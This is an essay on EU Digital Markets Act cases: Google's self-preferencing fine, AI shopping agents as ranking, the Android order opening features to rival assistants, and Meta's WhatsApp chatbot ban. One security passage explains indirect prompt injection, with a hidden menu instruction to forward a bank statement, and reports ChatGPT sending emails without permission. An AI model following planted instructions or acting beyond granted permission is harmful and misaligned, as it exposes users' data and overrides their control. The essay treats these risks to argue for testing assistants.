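Whether this ended the abuse is still in dispute. In July 2026 a Stockholm court awarded damages to Klarna, which had bought the comparison site PriceRunner in 2022. PPC Land's headline on the judgment puts the loss at £950 million and reports that the court found the abuse never stopped. Google has told another tribunal that the abuse did stop, according to Law360's *Google Says Shopping Search Remedy Ended Antitrust Abuse*.

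### From one case to a standing duty

Article 6(5) of the DMA bars gatekeepers from ranking their own services and products more favourably than similar ones from other companies, and requires their ranking conditions to be transparent, fair and non-discriminatory. These rules have applied to Google Search since 7 March 2024. The Commission opened an investigation that month and took 28 months to reach a decision, compared with more than seven years from Foundem's complaint to the 2017 fine.

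On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €460 million in *Case DMA.100193* (2026). The decision covers shopping, flights, trains, hotels, local places, maps, translation, sports results and games, including a version of solitaire that people can play on the results page.

According to PPC Land, the Commission asked whether Google offered a service distinct from its search engine, whether other companies offered similar services that also appeared in the results, and whether Google treated its own more favourably. In its reasoning, a box of results becomes a distinct service once users can filter and compare offers in it with a view to buying. Two services can be similar because they do the same job, even if customers would not substitute one for the other. Favourable treatment includes showing a service more often, giving it more information or pictures, and letting users do more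 with it.

Google objected that there was no evidence of harm to rival sites, suppliers or users. The Commission replied that it did not need such evidence, so it can prohibit a feature without asking whether users are better off with it.

### Google's new results page

The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply, until around 21 September. Google could either give similar services the same prominence or remove the prominence of its own. On 8 September it introduced a new layout for European travel and local searches. *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a layout with one specialised search engine at the top, two more below it with less detail, and then a row of hotels, airlines or restaurants without real-time prices. Google has also dropped its free product listings in Europe.

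A Google official called this the biggest fall in quality in the search engine's history. The company's senior vice-president Nick Fox said the changes were "boosting online intermediaries at the expense of local businesses". Stanciuc points out that all the figures behind the warning are Google's own, but the complaint is plausible. Treating comparison services equally doesn't necessarily help the businesses they compare. For example, a hotel that used to get bookings straight from Google may now have to pay a commission to a booking site.

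It is also unclear whether the rivals have gained much in shopping. The search marketing company BrightEdge looked at a new box for comparison sites in Germany, France, Italy and Spain, and found Google Shopping there 16 to 35 times as often as the next-largest service (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Shopping Dominating The European Product Search Results Post DMA*). This shows that a rival may gain little from being allowed into the box. It doesn't prove bias, since Google Shopping may have more offers that match what people search for.

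*Google Self-Preferencing* (Januschewsky, 2026) reports a comparison by a campaign group, the Initiative for Neutral Search. In August 2024, Google's own travel adverts were at the top of a search for things to do in Brussels, and they were still there on 26 September 2026, five days after the deadline. The Commission can impose penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day of non-compliance, or about €49 million a day on Google's 2025 figures, but only after a further decision.

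The decision does not cover AI Overviews and AI Mode, the Google Search features that answer questions with generated text. According to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026), Google has proposed ways to apply the same principles to them, and talks continue. These features are the closest thing in Google Search to an agent that chooses for the user.

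### When there is only one result

If the Commission designated an AI agent as a virtual assistant, the agent's choice of one shop to buy a washing machine from would count as ranking under Article 6(5). The DMA's definition of ranking names virtual assistants and applies "irrespective of whether only one result is presented or communicated". Its drafters had voice assistants in mind, which usually read out a single answer.

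It is harder to say what equal treatment would mean for an agent. On a search page, Google can put two comparison services side by side in boxes of the same size. An agent that buys one machine can give the sale to only one shop, however fair it is. The most workable reading is that the agent must apply the same criteria to every shop, and ownership must not affect the result. The provider's own shop could then win most of the time, if its offers were the best by those criteria. Where several offers are about equally good, the agent could pick one at random or show them all to the user. Showing them all would be easier to check, but the user would have to do some of the work they wanted to delegate.

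The Commission held that Google does not treat rivals equally if, without justification, it makes them become its business partners to get the same prominence. The same reasoning would apply to an agent that could buy from its provider's own shop without a partnership contract, but from other shops only if they had signed one. The provider would have to justify that requirement. Security might be a good reason for some of it, such as checking that a shop is real before sending it money.

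The rule would protect shops better than it protected Foundem, a comparison site. The Commission treated Google's product box as a distinct service because comparing offers goes beyond what a search engine does. But a shopping agent ordinarily compares offers, so there may be no distinct service that must be treated the same as its rivals. An agent could then lawfully do a comparison site's whole job. If Google put the same agent inside its search engine, though, the comparison might count as a distinct service again.

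The ban on favouring one's own products would not cover payment from an independent seller, because the provider doesn't own that seller. The requirement for fair and transparent ranking conditions might cover it.

### Changing the owner and asking again

A regulator could test whether ownership affects an agent's choice by setting up two imitation shops that offer the same washing machine at the same price, with the same delivery date, reviews and return terms. It would repeat the same request, with one shop belonging to the agent's provider in half the runs and the other shop belonging to it in the rest. The regulator would randomise which shop the agent found first and use a fresh account for each run so that the agent remembered nothing from earlier ones.

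A neutral agent should choose the provider's shop about half the time. If it chose that shop in 560 of 1,000 runs, the margin of error would be about three percentage points, so the true rate would probably be between 53% and 59%, which is evidence of bias. If it chose that shop in 56 of 100 runs, the margin would be about ten points, and the result could easily be chance. A single complaint from a shop that lost a sale is almost no evidence of bias.

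The regulator could also measure the bias in dollars by lowering the independent shop's price until the agent chose each shop equally often. If the independent shop had to charge $30 less for a $700 machine, belonging to the provider would be worth $30 a sale to the other shop. This would help distinguish a trivial preference from one that could put a competitor out of business.

The test would miss some kinds of favouritism. A provider could tell its agent to prefer shops that accept a particular wallet when only its own shop does. Changing the owner's name would then make no difference. Google similarly demoted pages without original content, a neutral-sounding criterion that hit comparison sites in particular. To catch this, the regulator would have to change the wallet, the delivery service and the other features one at a time, and check whether the agent gives each more weight than users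 do. Some users do want one wallet for everything, so preferring shops that accept it isn't necessarily a pretext.

An agent might never visit imitation shops, or might rate them as less trustworthy because they are new. The provider could run the test more easily on a copy of its system, using real shops' data but changing the owners. Under the DMA, the Commission can demand data, algorithms and information about testing, and the gatekeeper must demonstrate that it complies. The Commission could therefore ask the provider for the test results and repeat a sample of the tests itself. It would have to do this regularly, because an update to the model could change the result.

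### How the Commission designates a service

All of this applies only if the provider is a gatekeeper for the service. To qualify by size, a company must offer the service in at least three member states and have had either an EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last financial year. The service must also have had at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in each of the last three years.

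The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) lists seven gatekeepers at the end of 2025: Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Apple, Booking, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft. Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft offer personal agents to the public. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not on the list. A gatekeeper's duties apply only to particular services, and none of Alphabet's eight is a virtual assistant.

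The Commission doesn't decide on the thresholds alone. Apple Ads and Apple Maps reached them, but in February 2026 the Commission accepted Apple's argument that the two services weren't important gateways between businesses and users. After a market investigation, the Commission can also designate a service that falls short of the thresholds. It opened two such investigations in November 2025, into Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

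The three-year requirement is a serious delay for an agent. OpenAI brought Dots to the EU in December 2026. If the Commission counted Dots as a service separate from ChatGPT, Dots could not have three full years of qualifying user numbers until about the start of 2030. ChatGPT as a whole would meet the requirement sooner. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature alone in the six months to September 2025.

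The count of business users may be a bigger obstacle. For a virtual assistant, the DMA's annex counts developers who make their software accessible through the assistant, which leaves out shops that an agent visits by screen automation. For a search engine, the annex counts businesses whose websites are in the index, whether or not they asked to be there. Bostoen and Krämer want the Commission to amend the annex to also cover businesses that an agent merely calls upon. The Commission could do this without new legislation.

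The Commission withdrew Facebook Marketplace's designation because of this count. Meta had removed business users from the service and restricted it to sales between consumers, and the Commission found that fewer than 10,000 business users remained in 2024. An agent's provider could hardly remove every shop. But if only shops with a formal connection counted, it could keep the number down by reaching more shops through screen automation instead.

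### Built in or standalone

The DMA defines a virtual assistant as software that processes "demands, tasks or questions" and on that basis gives access to other services or controls connected devices. Bostoen and Krämer favour this category for agents and think it brings the right duties, including Article 6(5). They expect the category to fit less well as agents start to act on needs that users haven't expressed. Meta was among the organisations that supported or gave input to their project, although Bostoen and Krämer say the views are their own.

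Göhsl (2025), a law professor at Münster, argues in *Future proofing the DMA for Agentic AI* that a standalone shopping agent fits none of the DMA's categories. He accepts that the DMA covers an agent built into a designated service as a feature of that service, such as the Meta AI chatbot in WhatsApp. An online marketplace is an intermediation service because it has contracts with both sellers and buyers, whereas an agent acts only for the buyer and can use a shop's website without a contract with the shop. Göhsl also treats an agent inside a designated service as standalone if people use it for a different purpose from the service, as they did with Marketplace inside Facebook.

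His argument about contracts is convincing for marketplaces, but the definition of a virtual assistant doesn't mention contracts with businesses. For virtual assistants, the disagreement is about whether an agent that buys a washing machine is giving its user "access to other services". Bostoen and Krämer's reading seems more natural for an agent that opens Booking.com or calls a taxi app, but it is less obvious for one that deals with a shop on its own and reports back when the machine is on its way.

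Article 6(5) doesn't necessarily cover an agent built into a designated service either. It applies to ranking, which the DMA defines for search engines, marketplaces, social networks, video platforms and virtual assistants, but not for operating systems. Google's agent could therefore fall under the rule inside Google Search but not inside Android. Article 6(7), the interoperability duty, is more relevant to Android.

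Göhsl proposes two ways to close the gap. Legislators could replace the fixed list of services with a general definition, or let the Commission add services to the list, as the EU's AI Act lets it add high-risk uses of AI. Either would be faster than passing new legislation for each technology. But companies would find it harder to know in advance whether the rules apply to them, and the Commission would have more power to decide whom it regulates. EU law also reserves essential choices for legislators. Göhsl thinks his second proposal respects that limit, but a company whose service the Commission added would probably challenge that in court.

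### Whether to act now

The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), an American research group that tends to be sceptical of regulation, argues for more caution in *The DMA Meets the New Intermediaries*. It agrees that standalone agents may fall outside the DMA but doesn't conclude that the EU should extend the list. Almost every duty in the DMA comes from an old case against a large technology company, and AI markets may develop differently. OpenAI and Anthropic grew large even though Google and Meta had far more user data. People also gain little from others using the same AI model, unlike with a messaging app, which is useless without other users. Rules written before the market settles could discourage new companies, while ordinary competition law is slow but can adapt.

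Much of this evidence concerns AI models, but the danger with agents is that a new company may well build an equally good model and still fail to attract people whose current agent has years of their receipts. Agents could also acquire network effects of their own, as Tencent's test of assistants that contact each other suggests. The Google Shopping case is a reason not to wait before acting, because Foundem needed fifteen years to get a final judgment.

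ICLE has a good point about the present, though, because several large providers are still competing and nobody has shown that one of them favours its own shop at a rival's expense. Google's new results page is also a warning that a ban without any test of harm can make a service less useful before it makes the market more competitive. Bostoen and Krämer, who are much more favourable to the DMA than ICLE is, call agents as gatekeepers the more distant danger and don't think it justifies changing the DMA's duties yet.

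The Commission has chosen a middle course for now. It published its first review of the DMA, *Report on the Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026), on 28 April, after a consultation that drew over 450 contributions, according to Tech Policy Press' *What the EU's First Digital Markets Act Review Actually Changes*. Machine Herald (2026), an AI-written news site that cites Tech Policy Press, reports that the Commission will not add generative AI or any other category to the list of services, but will assess whether some AI services count as virtual assistants, a category in which it had designated no company. The law firm Pinsent Masons says the review lists AI as an enforcement priority.

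This follows Bostoen and Krämer's short-term advice and puts off Göhsl's. It avoids years of negotiation over new legislation, but the first provider that the Commission designates can use Göhsl's arguments to challenge the decision. The DMA also lets the Commission designate companies early if they are likely to become entrenched soon, and impose a limited set of duties on them, including interoperability and data portability. Article 6(5) is not among those duties, so the provider of a fast-growing agent could have to open it to competitors while remaining free to favour its own shop.

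## The EU order to open Android to rival assistants

On 16 July 2026, a week before it fined Google over its search rankings, the European Commission ordered the company to open Android, its phone operating system, to rival AI assistants. Google must give other companies' assistants the same access to 11 Android features that its own assistant, Gemini, has. Foundem's problem was that few people saw it, but a rival assistant on an Android phone has a more basic one, because it may be unable to do the job even after a user installs it.

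About 60% of mobile users in Europe have an Android phone, according to *Alphabet specification proceedings*, the European Commission's Q&A page on the decision. They can already install ChatGPT, Claude or Perplexity. Kleidermacher and Liderman (2026), who work on Android security at Google, say in *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* that tens of millions of people use such apps on Android every day. But the Commission says that Android stops user-installed assistants from doing much of what Gemini can do inside other apps.

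### What Article 6(7) requires

Article 6(7) of the DMA obliges the gatekeeper for an operating system to give other companies free and effective interoperability with the same hardware and software features that its own services use. The only exception is that the gatekeeper may take measures to protect the integrity of its system (roughly, its ability to work as designed without tampering) if they are strictly necessary and proportionate and the gatekeeper can justify them.

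This duty has applied to Android since March 2024, but "effective interoperability" is a broad term. The DMA therefore lets the Commission open a specification proceeding to set out what a gatekeeper must do. According to the European Commission's *Consultation on the proposed measures for interoperability with Google Android*, the Commission must send the gatekeeper draft measures within three months of opening a proceeding, invite comments, and adopt a binding decision within six months. It opened the Android case on 27 January 2026 and published its draft measures on 27 April.

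The procedure doesn't determine whether Google has broken the law, and it can't end in a fine, though the Commission can fine Google later for ignoring the measures. The Commission also didn't have to show how many users rivals had lost. Android does close some features to rival assistants, and it is plausible, but not established, that this would push users towards Gemini.

### Ordering dinner with a rival assistant

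Suppose someone chopping onions asks an assistant to order "the usual" from a Thai restaurant. The assistant needs four kinds of access to the phone, which the Commission calls invocation, context, actions and resources.

Invocation means reaching the assistant. Many phones have a chip that listens for "Hey Google" even when the screen is off, and Google kept this always-on detection for its own services. Someone who is cooking has to wash their hands, unlock the phone and open an app to use a rival. This is a small nuisance, but it comes with every request, so many people would probably just use Google's assistant.

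Next, the assistant has to work out what "the usual" is, which it may find in the delivery app's past orders or in a confirmation email. Gemini can use a system called AppSearch to search data that many apps store on the phone, all in one place, while a rival has to get the data from each app separately. A rival that can't get it must ask the cook for the restaurant, the dish and the address, which could take as long as ordering by hand.

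The assistant then has to act, and Android offers two main ways to do so. With App Functions, an app's developer prepares tasks that an assistant can call directly, much as WeChat's developers do for Xiaowei. If the developer has prepared nothing, the assistant can use screen automation, which runs in a separate virtual window and leaves the phone free for other things. Google reserved Android's tool for this, Computer Control, for its own services, so a rival assistant could recommend a green curry but had to leave the ordering to the user.

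Finally, an assistant needs enough of the phone's resources to finish a task. Phones limit what apps can do in the background to save battery, so an assistant without special permission may stop halfway, after adding a meal to the basket but before paying for it. It may also need an AI model that runs on the phone, which can respond faster than one in a data centre and keeps more of the user's data on the device.

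Alba Ribera Martínez, who writes on EU competition law, argues in Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the Gate* (2026) that a gap at any one of these stages makes fair competition unrealistic. She is clearly right about the dinner example, since an assistant that hears and understands the request but can't open the delivery app is no help. Some other tasks depend less on the phone. OpenAI's Dots can use their cloud computer to order from a restaurant's website without an Android app. The EU order matters most for services that people use mainly through apps and for requests that depend on what is on the phone.

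### The eleven features

The Commission counts 11 features in the four groups. For five of them, Google may require a rival to obtain a certificate first.

| Group | Feature | What a rival assistant can do with it | Certificate? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Invocation | Long press on the home button or navigation handle | Open on top of the current screen and use what is on it | No |
| Invocation | Always-on wake word detection | Respond to its own wake word, even with the display off | No |
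| Context | Centralised access to app data on the device | Search data that the apps and the user have chosen to share | Yes |
| Context | Context-aware intelligence | Make unprompted suggestions, such as showing a flight number during a call | Yes |
| Context | Ambient data | Receive live input from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| Actions | Structured on-device integration | Call tasks that apps make available, such as sending a message | Yes |
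| Actions | Screen automation | Operate apps by imitating the user | Yes |
| Actions | System integration | Change settings, such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Resources | System-level on-device models | Use the phone's built-in models, including Gemini Nano, on equal terms | No |
| Resources | On-device model implementation | Install and run its own models on the phone | No |
| Resources | Background execution | Keep working while the user does something else | No |

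Structured integration also covers eight of Google's own apps, including Gmail, Calendar, Maps and Messages. Ribera Martínez lists access to Google's apps separately and so counts 12 features.

Google can't charge for any of this, and it must make the features work on other manufacturers' Android phones as well. A rival's access must be as effective as Google's own, without needlessly awkward settings. Google also can't require users to make the rival their default assistant first, so someone could keep Gemini for directions and use another assistant for shopping. When Google adds a function to one of the 11 features, rivals must get it at the same time as Gemini. Phone makers may still choose which assistant to pre-install or set as the default, and may charge for that placement, so a small company with equal access to the phone could be outbid for the position where most people start.

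Google must apply the measures in Android 18, the next major version, by 1 August 2027. But it has until 1 August 2028, with Android 19, to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at once. The April draft had set deadlines in early 2027, and the delay could matter given how fast Muse gained users.

### Checking that access is equal

Equal effectiveness is hard to measure. When the Commission ordered Apple to open iPhone features to other companies' devices in 2025, it set figures for the speed and delay of a Wi-Fi connection. An analysis on a Wolters Kluwer blog found no comparable figures for wake words in the April draft. The final decision is even looser in places. The draft would have required Google to create or open a programming interface through which rivals could register a wake word, whereas the decision requires only that they be able to register one.

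Ribera Martínez thinks this will make Google harder to supervise. Anyone can test a documented interface against its documentation, but to check an outcome, the Commission has to study how the whole phone behaves. The looser wording has some merit, though, because Google could publish an interface that works badly, and that would breach a duty to produce a result.

The Commission could have Gemini and a rival order the same dinner on the same phone a hundred times and compare their success rates. But if the rival failed more often, the cause might be its model rather than its access to the phone. A better test would use the same model with Gemini's access and then with a rival's, but this would need Google's cooperation. Outsiders will also see less of Google's progress than they would have under the draft, which would have required Google to supply a publishable version of every report when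 it was due. The decision requires this only for the final report on each feature, and for the others if the Commission asks.

### Google as examiner of its rivals

Certification is the largest change from the April draft. Google can set privacy, security and integrity conditions for the five features, but not commercial ones, and it must apply them equally to everyone. It has to publish draft terms by 1 February 2027 and final terms by 1 May, when it must also start accepting applications. Each assessment may take at most four weeks. Bologa (2026) adds in *Europe Can Open Phones to Rival AI Without Closing the Door on Privacy* that Google's own services must meet the same conditions.

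A rival can apply to Google or to an independent certifier, but accounts differ on how independent the certifiers will be. Kleidermacher and Liderman, two Google executives, complain that an app could qualify through a certifier without any oversight by Google. Ribera Martínez, who cites the measures paragraph by paragraph, says Google approves the certifiers, can revoke certificates and appoints the body that hears appeals. Both accounts of how apps are approved can be true if Google picks the certifiers but doesn't review each decision. The accounts are harder to reconcile on revocation, because Ribera Martínez says Google has that power, while the executives write as if Google stood to lose it.

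Her main criticism is that Google has gained control over its competitors' entry. The five features include nearly everything that lets an assistant understand a request and carry it out, so a rival can't match Gemini at tasks like arranging dinner until it is certified. Some conditions are also vague. One requires an assistant to be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", which leaves the examiner a lot of discretion. Google may also temporarily suspend a certified assistant if it has consistent evidence of practices that could cause users immediate harm, and she finds no clear standard for that evidence. A mistaken suspension of even a week could send many of a small rival's users back to Gemini.

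In its 2025 decision on Apple, the Commission said that a gatekeeper must not have discretion over who benefits from interoperability. It also held that the DMA's exception covers the integrity of the system, and that legislators had considered and rejected broader exceptions for security and data protection. Ribera Martínez sees a plain contradiction with the Android decision. She thinks the likelier explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than the connected devices in the Apple case. That distinction would be sensible, since an agent that can open a banking app can do far more damage than a pair of headphones, but it doesn't explain why a competitor should examine the agents.

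Bologa reports that people can opt out of certification for a particular service on their own phone, so an assistant that Google has rejected, or not yet assessed, could still order dinner for someone who wants it to. The opt-out limits Google's power over its rivals more directly than any appeals body could, but it is also the part of the decision that worries Google's security staff most.

### How dangerous the access is

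Kleidermacher and Liderman call such loopholes "a gift to scammers". A caller who claims to be from the bank could talk someone into installing an "assistant", opting out of certification and letting it operate the real banking app.

This danger is real, and a consent screen is weak protection against it because the victim believes that consenting is the safe thing to do. A waiting period or a blunt warning would stop some of these scams, but it would also put off people who want an honest rival, and the decision forbids needless friction. Google's post cites worldwide scam losses of $442 billion in a year, but that figure covers scams of all kinds and is little help in estimating how many more the opt-out would cause.

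Google also complains about access to ambient data. Any app may request live access to the microphone, camera and screen without a certificate, which Kleidermacher and Liderman describe as continuous, hidden access for unvetted apps. The Commission says rivals get this access under the same conditions for user consent and awareness as Google, so "hidden" seems too strong if those conditions work. The Commission refused Google's request to restrict the feature but, according to Bologa, left open the possibility of another request.

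An honest assistant can also do harm. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a web page or an email, and the agent follows them. A restaurant's menu might contain a hidden instruction to forward the user's last bank statement. Agents also make mistakes without an attacker. Bologa cites a researcher's report in *Nature* that ChatGPT sent emails from the researcher's account without explicit permission, after being told only to "continue". This is a single case, but it shows why permission to read a mailbox shouldn't include permission to send email from it. Gemini also reads menus and emails, so these risks are a reason to test every assistant, including Google's.

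In *The DMA should not undercut security & privacy for Europeans*, Google argues that a safer arrangement already exists, in which phone makers help vet the assistants that use Android's capabilities. Manufacturers have good reason to check what they build into phones that carry their name. But under this arrangement a rival needs a deal with each manufacturer, and a user who prefers an assistant without such a deal can't install it and give it the same access.

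Apple (2026) made many of the same objections to the April draft, although the measures don't bind it. Apple has an interest in the outcome because Article 6(7) also applies to the iPhone. It complained that the draft left user consent as the system's only protection. The later certification scheme addresses this objection for five features but not for ambient data.

As an alternative, Apple also proposed that rivals send their requests to the operating system's own trusted agent. A rival would ask for "the usual", and the system's agent would look it up, place the order and report back without showing the rival the mailbox. This would reduce what a careless or malicious assistant could access. But it would also put the gatekeeper's agent in the middle of every task, where it could learn what rivals' customers want, and no rival could do the job better than the agent it depended on.

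Google also objects that the order conflicts with the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers to design products with security in mind. Twelve security specialists signed Google's post, several from companies that test and certify products. One, Rubén Lirio of the testing company DEKRA, wants limits in place before Google opens the features. Another, Jose Ruiz of Applus+ Laboratories, says Europe can have both competition and security. The signatories seem to disagree with the Commission mostly about when the checks should happen and how strict they should be, and the 2027 certification terms could still settle both questions.

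### What the new assistant learns

Even a perfectly secure assistant can learn more than its user would like. To move a meeting, it has to read an email, check a calendar and send a reply, and Bologa points out that the user has then authorised another company to handle private information. Opening Android lets rivals compete but doesn't necessarily limit what each of them learns, so a person who tries three assistants may end up letting three companies read their email.

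Opening Android to rivals can also improve privacy. Someone who distrusts Google's use of data can switch to a company that collects less or processes more of it on the phone, but only if that company has enough access to Android to be useful. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, still applies to rivals that process personal data, even after the user clicks "allow". But a company can keep data secure, have the user's permission and still collect more than the task needs.

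Bologa proposes tests for the certification stage. An assistant would have to rearrange a meeting while facing a malicious invitation, an attempt to send data to an unapproved service and a calendar permission that the user had withdrawn. Gemini would take the same tests. The tests would make a vague condition such as "adequately hardened" more measurable, which would also help with Ribera Martínez's worry about Google's discretion.

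### The case before the General Court

On 28 September 2026 Alphabet and Google Ireland asked the EU's General Court to annul the Android decision in full or in part (Case T-639/26), according to the official notice cited by Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation. The Commission issued a second order on 16 July, which requires Google to share search data with other search engines. Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data* confirms that Google has challenged both orders, though news reports can give the impression of a single appeal. The warning in the headline of Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) relates to the search data.

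Google says its challenges are based on privacy and security. The Commission argued in the Apple case that only integrity counts, which is an obstacle to Google's argument. But the Commission may have made that position harder to defend by accepting privacy and security conditions for five Android features.

Apple's submission makes different legal arguments, which could also come up in court. Apple reads Article 6(7) as covering features that a gatekeeper already uses for its own separate services, and says the draft went further by requiring new capabilities and uses that Google doesn't pursue itself. Apple also objects that the Commission treated the same software both as part of the operating system and as a service that competes on it. This matters most for on-device models such as Gemini Nano, which the Commission regards as part of Android. Apple says that free access to models that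 cost billions of dollars to develop is free-riding. If the court agreed that the models are a separate product, it could strike out the rules on them and keep those on wake words and screen automation.

An action for annulment doesn't suspend an EU decision unless the court orders a suspension. The General Court took four years to rule on the Google Shopping fine, so the 2027 deadline will probably pass before the court rules on this decision.

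Google might instead withdraw Gemini's special access in the EU, or severely limit it, so that every assistant is equally weak. Daring Fireball's *European Commission* (2026), a post on a technology blog, describes this scenario and also predicts that new features will reach Europe late or never, since Google must prepare them for rivals first. Some delay seems likely. If Google withdrew access fully, it would lose its best means of getting Gemini to most of Europe's phone users, though its cuts to the European search page show that it will sometimes remove a feature rather than share the space.

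### A user with one dominant agent

The order would make leaving Gemini practical for someone who relies on it for nearly everything. According to Sood (2026), in *Google is pushing back against opening up Android AI and Search*, users could eventually choose ChatGPT as their preferred assistant and call it by voice. They could also try a rival on one task, such as ordering dinner, which is much easier than switching all at once. Gemini would then have to compete for each task, even among users who never leave.

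The user's history with Gemini would not transfer to a new assistant. The new assistant could reconstruct some of it from receipts, appointments and past orders, which are often on the phone in apps that it may now read. It would not get what Gemini had learned in conversation, such as a child's allergy or a dislike of one particular restaurant. The Android decision doesn't deal with the portability of that kind of memory.

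The order also doesn't govern which restaurant an assistant picks. A rival with full access to the phone could send every meal order to whichever restaurant paid it most, and the ban on self-preferencing in Article 6(5) wouldn't stop that. The order protects users by letting them switch to another assistant, but that only helps if they notice that their meals have got worse or more expensive.

The order could even strengthen the dominant agent if that agent is Muse or a dot. Apple complains that Meta and OpenAI can expand in AI services without comparable obligations. If the Commission designated one of their agents as a virtual assistant, the provider would have to open its own features to others, because Article 6(7) applies to virtual assistants as well as operating systems.

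The order also binds only Google. App Functions work only if an app's developer has chosen to offer them. Screen automation doesn't need the developer's help, but a delivery company that objected could still try to detect the assistant and log the customer out, as WeChat did to users of the Doubao phone.

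## The dispute over rival assistants on WhatsApp

On 15 October 2025 Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses so that no general-purpose AI assistant except its own, Meta AI, could use the app to reach people. An Android user could still install ChatGPT, but could no longer message it on WhatsApp. Italian, Brazilian and EU authorities intervened. Since June 2026 an EU order has required Meta to let rivals back in free of charge while the European Commission investigates.

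### An assistant as a contact

Companies connect their systems to WhatsApp through the WhatsApp Business API. A shop might use it to send order notifications. An assistant that uses it appears in WhatsApp as a contact, so the user doesn't have to install another app. The assistant receives the messages the user sends it but can't read their other chats.

Meta used to encourage rival assistants on WhatsApp, and from 2022 it promoted conversations with AI chatbots as the app's future, according to the interim decision of Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025). It charged for these conversations until November 2024, then made the messages free. Luzia, an assistant from the Spanish company Elcano, paid about $5,000 a month after its launch in 2023, and its payments had passed $1 million little more than a year later.

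By autumn 2025, ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity were on WhatsApp, along with smaller assistants such as Luzia, Zapia and Poke. Poke, made by the Californian start-up Interaction, is the closest of these to a personal agent. It connects to a user's email, calendar and files, and can draft replies, move meetings or book trips after a short exchange of texts.

The new terms bar AI companies from the interface when AI is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" they offer, and Meta decides "in its sole discretion" whether it is. A restaurant may still use AI to take orders, so the terms could allow a seller's bot but exclude the customer's own assistant. The ban applied immediately to newcomers and from 15 January 2026 to assistants already on WhatsApp. OpenAI offered to help pay for the infrastructure, and Elcano asked Meta to exempt some types of message.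 According to AGCM, neither proposal produced a result.

### How many people used them

Italians used ChatGPT on WhatsApp more than people in any other country. AGCM published only ranges, which put ChatGPT's Italian users on WhatsApp at 500,000 to 1 million a week and no more than 500,000 a day. Meta AI had 500,000 to 1 million daily users on WhatsApp in Italy. WhatsApp has 37 million Italian users, according to PPC Land, so Meta AI reached at most about 3% of them a day, although it had been part of the app since March. Only a minority of WhatsApp users were using an assistant there when Meta banned its rivals, and the authorities acted mostly on how they expected the market to develop.

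Evidence from two companies suggests that many people don't follow an assistant from WhatsApp to its own app. In 2024 Elcano tried to shift people from WhatsApp to Luzia's own app, and its monthly users fell by 50–60%. Elcano expected at most half of its WhatsApp users to follow it after the ban. OpenAI told AGCM that most people who used ChatGPT on WhatsApp had never used it before, and that very few downloaded the app when OpenAI prompted them to.

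Both companies wanted AGCM to intervene, so they had reason to stress their losses. But Luzia's failed move came before the dispute, so it is harder to dismiss as evidence. It also suggests that these users were more attached to WhatsApp than to the assistant. This lock-in differs from the kind an agent's memory creates, and it favours whoever owns the messaging app.

### Meta's reasons

A Meta spokesperson said chatbots had "put a strain on our systems that they were not designed to support", according to Reuters' *Italy watchdog orders Meta to halt WhatsApp terms barring rival AI chatbots* (2025). Some strain is plausible, since people may send an assistant far more messages than they send an airline. But Elcano saw no inherent difference between its conversations and those of other businesses, and Meta could have reduced the load less drastically by limiting volume or charging a price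 based on cost.

Meta also argued that assistants don't need WhatsApp and that the ban affected only a minority of them. Gemini, Grok and Claude all succeeded without it. Elcano replied that large companies have other ways to reach people but small ones often don't, and Interaction pointed out that Meta itself had chosen WhatsApp as the main place to spread Meta AI. Meta's argument is strong for ChatGPT, which became the most popular chatbot through its own website, but weak for Poke, which Interaction built to work inside messaging apps. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission's full decision, published in October 2026, rejected both the technical argument and the claim that access was unnecessary.

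### Italy, Brazil and the Commission

AGCM had been investigating Meta since July 2025 for building Meta AI into WhatsApp. It added the new terms to the case in November and ordered Meta to suspend them in Italy a month later. AGCM's announcement of the order, *A576* (2025), said the ban on rival assistants could cause "serious and irreparable harm to competition" before the investigation ended. Meta responded by exempting phone numbers with an Italian country code, according to Reuters. Tech Policy Press reports that Brazil's competition authority opened its own investigation and also secured an exemption, so users there could keep writing to other chatbots.

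The European Commission took longer, opening a case covering the rest of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein) in December 2025 and telling Meta on 9 February 2026 that it intended to impose interim measures. By then the ban had been in full effect for more than three weeks. On 4 March Meta readmitted its rivals for a fee. In April the Commission said the fee had the same effect as the ban and extended its case to Italy (*Commission sends Meta fresh charge sheet on possible interim measures*). In May Meta offered a month of free access, according to Morningstar's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*.

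On 9 June, the European Commission gave Meta five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025, including free access (*Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp*, 2026). The order lasts until the Commission reaches a final decision, or until June 2029 at the latest. If Meta disobeys, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its annual turnover.

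Meta appealed to the EU's General Court in August, according to Slaughter and May, the law firm advising it. As with Google's challenge over Android, the appeal alone doesn't suspend the order.

### Refusing to deal with a rival

Even a dominant company can usually choose whom it does business with, and under *Bronner* it must share an asset only if competitors can't do without it. In its case against Meta, the Commission avoids that condition by describing WhatsApp's interface as infrastructure "developed for and previously open to third parties".

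The legal basis for this is a 2025 judgment on Android Auto, Google's system for car screens. AGCM had penalised Google for keeping out an app from the Italian energy company Enel that finds and books charging stations. Clifford Chance (2025) explains that Google Maps potentially competed with the app. The Court of Justice held that *Bronner*'s strict condition doesn't apply to a platform that its owner developed for other companies to use. Steptoe, another law firm, adds that an abuse is easier to prove when a dominant company withdraws access than when it never gave any.

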